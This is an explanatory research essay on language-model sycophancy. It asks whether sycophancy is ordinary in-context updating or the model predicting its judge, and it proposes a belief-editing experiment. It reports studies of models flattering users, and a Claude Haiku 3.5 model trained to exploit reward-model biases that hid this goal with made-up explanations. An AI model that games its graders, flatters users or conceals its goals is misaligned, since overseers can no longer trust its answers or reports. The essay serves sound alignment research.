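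Newer models do respond to how credible a source appears. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on questions that the models normally answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

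An unsupported claim from the user still had more effect than the same claim from a neutral third party. But Shapira and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call factual sycophancy is a failure of *in-context updating*, the ordinary process of revising answers in response to new information. On this view, the model gives the user's opinion too much weight but isn't trying to please anyone.

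### Changing who sees the answer

To test this view, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. If agreement depends on the prospect of pleasing the user, models should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and a separate check showed that the models could correctly identify who would see their answers.

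This is evidence against a model that identifies its judge and then predicts what that judge wants to hear, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of human simulator. In both conditions, the prompt said that the score depended only on factual correctness, so even predicting the judge would have done little to make a model agree with the user. Training might also have led a model to always predict a typical human rater's judgement, in which case changing the audience in the prompt would not affect the prediction.

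The researchers also zeroed a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Sycophancy fell significantly and most other abilities survived, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not used any examples of such corrections to choose the weights, so this is a carry-over test with a positive result, showing that sycophancy and useful updating share some computation.

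The shared part may be a general function for using claims in the prompt, or something as simple as copying an answer option that the prompt mentions, rather than a model of a person. The different rates across models are also consistent with a general tendency to accept claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. On half of the questions, the models' initial answers were wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's low rates also mean that it missed many useful corrections.

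Some apparent sycophancy may be due to chance. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, observed that adding a user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, either towards the opinion or away from it. An experimenter who counts only the changes towards it will overestimate sycophancy. They suggest that sycophancy may often be a reflex, in which an uncertain model responds to the wording of the prompt without planning to mislead. Their detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. They found no sign that the detectors had learned a general feature of deception, such as an attempt to satisfy a judge.

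### A model that learned about its graders

One of the five situations that Wang and colleagues studied comes close to changing a model's beliefs about its judge. In earlier work, researchers had fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. Tests on unfamiliar examples showed that it had acquired a general drive to satisfy reward models. It had also learned to hide this goal, and gave made-up reasons for the chocolate in its recipes.

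The five remaining biases are the most informative because the model had read that reward models have them but had not practised exploiting them. If it acts on one of these, it is probably using what it learned about the judge and not just a practised habit. But the model might also have learned from the documents to associate recipes directly with chocolate. It is also weak evidence about ordinary training, because its developers taught it about the judge and then rewarded it for using that knowledge.

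A model that reasons in writing may mention its grader, for example by noting that the grader prefers long answers. This shows that the model can represent the grader's preferences, but not that they determine its answer. To test this, an experimenter could change "long" to "short" in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays long, the model may write long answers out of habit, without using the explanation it gave.

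### Editing the model's beliefs about its judge

A more decisive experiment would change what a network represents its judge as believing, without changing what it represents as true. Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on the answers of a judge called Dana, whose views the model can already predict. The experimenter would then:

1. Edit the weights or activations that the model uses to predict Dana, so that it predicts she thinks bats are birds.
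2. Check that the edit worked. The model should now say that Dana thinks bats are birds, but still use the fact that bats are mammals in other tasks.
3. Ask "Are bats birds?" in the format of the fine-tuning data, without mentioning Dana or anybody's opinion.
4. Repeat the experiment with the same edit to a person who had no part in the training.

The question about bats should not appear in the fine-tuning data. For comparison, the experimenter would also ask the unedited model the same question after a user says that bats are birds. The likely answers are:

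| What the model learned | "Are bats birds?" after the edit to Dana | Without the edit, when a user says they are |
|---|---|---|
| To call its model of Dana | Yes | No |
| To agree with opinions in the prompt | No | Yes |
| A shortcut, such as choosing the longer option | Depends on the options | Depends on the options |
| To report its own world model | No | No |

The edit to somebody else guards against a false positive. If the model answers "yes" after that edit too, the experimenter has probably changed what it represents about bats in general. Writing Dana's belief into the prompt would be easier than editing the model, but the model might then adopt the belief for other reasons, as the sycophancy experiments show.

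A "no" after the edit to Dana would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have made a separate copy of the model of Dana that the edit would not reach. The experimenter could look for a copy by testing whether the unedited network repeats mistakes Dana is known to make on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. If it does, but the edit to Dana's belief about bats does not change its answers, the network is probably predicting Dana with a computation other than the one the experimenter edited.
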